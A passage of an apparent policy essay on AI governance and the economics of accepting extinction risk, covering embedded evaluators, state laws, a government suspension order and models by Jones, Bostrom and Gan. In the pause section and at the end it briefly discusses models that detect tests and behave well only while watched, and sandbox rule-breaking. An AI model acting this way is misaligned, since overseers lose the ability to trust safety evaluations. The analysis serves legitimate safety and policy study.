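In most of these cases a company decided for itself what counted as responsible. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Ten days later it was already offering such abilities to the public in Fable 5, with safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including some from the British and American governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal way to bypass them. The testing was serious, but Anthropic, which wanted to sell the product, decided when the results were good enough.

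Karpf objects to this kind of arrangement even when a company's leaders are sincere. He mainly criticizes Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that supervisors can work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

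Pay is part of Karpf's reason. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company's success. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

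Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants a law to require them at every frontier company. METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that evaluators won't simply say what the company wants. But Anthropic controlled how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

Karpf's criticism is therefore strongest against voluntary evaluation as a permanent system. As a temporary source of information, voluntary evaluation is much better than nothing, because no outsider could have learned so much about Anthropic's rate of progress without the company's cooperation. A government could address the problem of pay by funding evaluators from a levy on the whole industry and barring them from jobs at the companies for a few years afterwards.

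### State laws and the bills before Congress

American states have so far mainly required AI companies to disclose what they do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported this approach in California, New York and Illinois because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Lawmakers could use these disclosures to write better rules later.

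According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026), which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

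These laws make it harder for a company to hide an accident or quietly abandon its own safety plan. They generally let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. It is too early to know whether they have prevented any harm. A state would also find it hard to enforce them against a Chinese company that publishes model weights online.

Three proposals before Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the present rate, open-weight models would catch up with today's best closed ones long before then.

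Amodei also wants the government to be able to block model releases, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against arbitrary or political decisions.

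An episode in June 2026 shows why he wants such limits. Citing national security, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details, and that the concern seemed to be about a trick that revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls. The order showed that a government can take a closed model out of use within hours, which would be valuable in an emergency. But nobody outside could check whether there was an emergency, and the same order would have done very little to restrict an open-weight model.

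### Competition and the limits on joint restraint

A company that waits for better safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work for safety reasons, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

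Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $100 million if its rival carries on, but only $20 million if the rival waits too. Each company values the added safety at $50 million. Neither will wait alone, but both would gain from an agreement to wait. Somebody has to enforce that agreement, because each company would be tempted to break it and take the other's customers.

Agreements also get harder as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse has a reverse form, in which one person's misjudgement can spoil a good plan that needs everyone's cooperation. If ten companies each independently have a 90% chance of joining a slowdown, the chance that all ten join is about 35%.

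Antitrust law is another obstacle because it exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question on the issue opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *AI & Antitrust*).

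Caution about safety agreements between companies is reasonable, because companies could use them to keep out new competitors or protect their prices. A law requiring the same tests of every company would avoid most of this problem. The companies would be following a rule made by elected officials, and they could gain from ignoring it only by breaking the law.

### The danger of narrow access

Having fewer holders of powerful AI seems to reduce the risk of misuse, but a single holder could do enormous harm by abusing its position, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist it with. Amodei warns that powerful AI could let someone seize power suddenly. A fully automated army of drones might obey an illegal order that soldiers may refuse. A government could also use AI to infer the most private details of every citizen's life from available information.

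Narrow access also has less dramatic drawbacks. Anthropic chose which organisations could protect themselves with Mythos Preview, and several were among the world's richest companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes people whom such a list would probably leave out. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants in places without a signal. They own their models, so no company can raise the price and no government can switch them off remotely. These are good examples, though Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software.

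They are also models that could hardly cause a catastrophe. A government could leave such models open and restrict only the few that testers find dangerous. It could divide authority over those few instead of multiplying the copies. Independent testers could judge the danger, a regulator could decide on release, and a court could overturn the decision. A developer or official who wanted to misuse the model would then need the cooperation of people who answer to somebody else.

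## Weighing the benefits against the chance of catastrophe

A regulator with the power to block a dangerous model still has to decide how much danger is too much. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work this out by weighing the benefits of AI against the chance of human extinction. The highest acceptable risk in their calculations ranges from well under 1% to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of extra wealth, longer lives and future generations.

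### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% Americans are used to. Each year it runs, the AI also has a small chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it and, if it survives, keeps the higher living standard permanently.

Jones needs a value for a year of life. Estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid a small risk of death put it at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year raises all later consumption by 10%. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the cost is a 1% chance of losing years that are each worth six times their consumption, which comes to 6% of consumption. The extra year is worth it. At a risk of 2% a year the cost is 12%, so society should never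 switch the AI on. In general, society should keep running it as long as:

g > δ × v

The growth rate is g, the yearly chance of extinction is δ, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop accepting the risk when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%.

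How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% total risk of extinction.

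Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people start using the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
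| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Consumption can only make people so satisfied, whereas a longer life is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. This supports selective growth, because if medical benefits justify most of the risk worth taking, a safer specialised system that supplied the cures would remove much of the reason to take it.

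Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% made up, and says the models are meant to show which considerations matter. The models leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pausing, and reported a year later that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

A similar model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a much stricter limit. With growth of 30% a year, a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% (benefits count for 3% less with each year of delay), the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is about 0.28%. The limit is this low largely because of how the paper measures consumption. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times a subsistence minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. With Jones's figure of six times,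 the limit in the same case would be about 16%. Jones's figure is easier to defend because it comes from evidence about what people pay for safety.

### Bostrom's test

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of money. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway, most within decades.

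On average, people have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once. The launch raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The test also gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 about 33, which lowers the limit to 44%.

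### How long to wait

The simple test compares launching now with never launching, but people could also launch later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In this formula, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

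A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone passes the simple test easily, but launching immediately could still be a serious mistake. Suppose research cuts that risk by 10% a year. The formula then gives a threshold of 19%, which the risk reaches after a little over nine years. Waiting until then raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be under four years. If research cut it by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that launching at once would be best.

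Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 is also too high for the near future. He says 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the best wait in the example would be about 20 years. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait by his own standard is probably between nine and 20 years.

In his refinements, a 3% discount rate usually lengthens the wait, and a better quality of life after success shortens it. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight also favours a shorter wait.

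### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom also separates the years before anyone can build the system from the period when a developer has it but hasn't released it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, he advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is often best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would, and usually best to then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely.

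Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system strong enough to overpower people isn't safe to study. The plan also requires a company to stop just when it has an enormously valuable product ready to sell. Bostrom acknowledges that no company is clearly ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

In another version, the developer runs safety tests, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, so the developer soon learns to wait. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would keep passing, however dangerous it was. This is a serious weakness in the plan because the newest models often suspect they are being tested.

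A badly run pause could also backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom says that for such reasons his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to the test

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about future generations. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if there may be no time for later work.

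He also doubts that most people have the preferences the calculation assumes. He expects that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in order to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

If survivors live equally long, a 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same average number of life-years per person as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes that his probability can stand for the share of people expected to die. Killing 97% of the world's population so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore also pass the test, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Hardly anyone would accept that, so total life-years can't be all that matters.

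A defender can reply that in the gamble everyone faces the same odds and each person's life expectancy rises, whereas in the killing most people die for the benefit of others. That difference is important, but the reply justifies the gamble by what each person stands to gain, so it should matter whether those people would choose to take it. This brings back Häggström's demand for consent.

Bostrom accepts that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he allows for caution about risk by counting additional years for less as they add up. With his figure for this discount, taken from health economics research, the limit in the simple test falls only from 97% to about 93%. That is still far from the answers Häggström expects, so either the figure understates people's caution or people object to something other than the odds.

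### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. As he now summarises it, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk, because a delay only postpones a good future, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of that future.

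In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, counting a billion-year future would raise the best time to wait from about nine years to about 170. That assumes nothing else could wipe out humanity first. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best wait would be about 38 years. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the best wait therefore depends on how dangerous waiting is.

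### Risk from time and risk from progress

*State risk* builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons. *Step risk*, also called transition risk, comes from moving to a new technology whose dangers nobody yet knows. Faster progress shortens the time spent in each dangerous situation, but people still have to make each transition.

Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until it develops good protection in 100 years, and that developing it carries a step risk of 5%. The total risk is about 15%. If progress were twice as fast, the cumulative state risk would fall from about 10% to 5%, and the total to about 10%. But if the faster pace also raised the step risk to 12%, the total would be about 17%.

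Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. One reason is that faster growth means less time at each level of technology. The other, which they explain in an earlier version, is that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. But faster growth increases the step risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

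The argument supports faster progress in technology as a whole much better than it supports faster AI. The earlier version is about accelerating every field at once, whereas AI companies would be speeding up a technology that may carry an unusually large step risk. The argument also depends on what causes the danger. In a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model ties existential risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. If so, the model gives little reason to expect the danger to fall as people get richer.

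Companies in a race may also choose differently from a government that weighs everyone's interests. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model such a race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, giving each company more resources always makes human-level AI arrive sooner but can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

### What a slowdown might achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses both kinds of risk to study the slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposes. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control during that period at 75%.

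Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below about 5% a month while delaying AI by no more than a year, so that a rival couldn't catch up. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

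One policy that could work is for a company to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company needs only an eighth of it for research on stronger AI, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, the total risk falls to 8%.

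Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss is that small only because the services become so much more valuable towards the end. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose 4.1% under a milder version with seven and a half months of initial safety work.

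None of these figures was measured. Gan assumes that safety research is just productive enough for a one-year pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a system of strict safety checks. If half of what researchers learned from early models didn't apply to later ones, the policy wouldn't work even at that level of productivity.

Gan's results partly conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. If safety research is equally productive throughout, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If researchers become three times as productive with stronger models, and half of the early lessons stop applying, the best pause begins about nine months in and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. In this example, the exact timing of the pause matters far less than whether the company pauses at all.

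### Learning before adopting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a related reason to wait in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). As Jones summarises their result, it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if some of the harms are irreversible.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth 100, and a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth −500. Adopting it now has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40. If waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefit but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If people could reverse the damage, with a total loss of 20, adopting now would be worth 88, which is better than waiting. This is the reasoning of Good's theorem, except that here getting the information means giving up some of the benefit.

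But waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If they can learn about a danger only by using the technology, they may learn more from limited use than from waiting, provided mistakes can be reversed. This approach suits many office tasks, but not the release of an open-weight model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Where the probabilities come from

There are no past extinctions caused by AI to estimate from, so these models rely on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest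 figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts estimated that practical, affordable precautions would lower it to about 12%.

These figures shouldn't be used in Jones's or Bostrom's formulas, because the study's definition of catastrophe included not only more than a million deaths but also a loss of more than $100 billion, which is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments on the chance of 800 million or more deaths by 2030 produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%.

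Estimates of the chance of extinction vary even more. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01% (LeCun) to above 95% (Yudkowsky), with 10–25% for Amodei and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton. *Superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 0.38%. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, according to Gan. The figures for named individuals come from a website run by a group that campaigns for a pause, and people didn't all answer the same question.

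Growiec and Prettner also show how such large differences can arise. They divide the path to disaster into four steps: people build AI that can do all valuable work, it takes over the main decisions, its goals are wrong from the start, or its goals are right at first but go wrong later. The total is:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 20% chance, the total chance is about 1.4%. If every step has an 80% chance, it is about 61%. Two people whose estimates for each step differ fourfold can therefore differ more than fortyfold on the total.

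This total accounts for the chance that nobody builds such AI. If all four chances are 50%, the total is 19%, but the risk once someone has built it is 37.5%. A person deciding whether to launch a system should use the 37.5% figure.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy weighed science's benefits to health and income against the danger of engineered pandemics. He found that more science was clearly worthwhile if he ignored the possibility of civilisation ending. When he included it, the answer depended on how much he valued the distant future and on whether he used forecasts from superforecasters or from subject experts, who were much more worried.

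### Disagreement that better forecasts wouldn't settle

Suppose everyone agreed that launching a superintelligent system today would carry a 10% risk of extinction. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, that risk is too high to accept for wealth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. Someone who counts future generations would still want to wait if waiting made the system safer. Better forecasts can't settle how much future generations should count, or whether anyone may take that risk without the consent of those affected.

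Researchers could still learn much more about how quickly safety work reduces risk, which strongly affects the results in both Bostrom's and Gan's models. Companies can measure how often a particular fault occurs, as Anthropic did with rule-breaking in its weakened sandbox. But nobody knows how much lowering that rate reduces the chance of catastrophe, particularly when the newer model is also more capable and more likely to suspect it is being tested.
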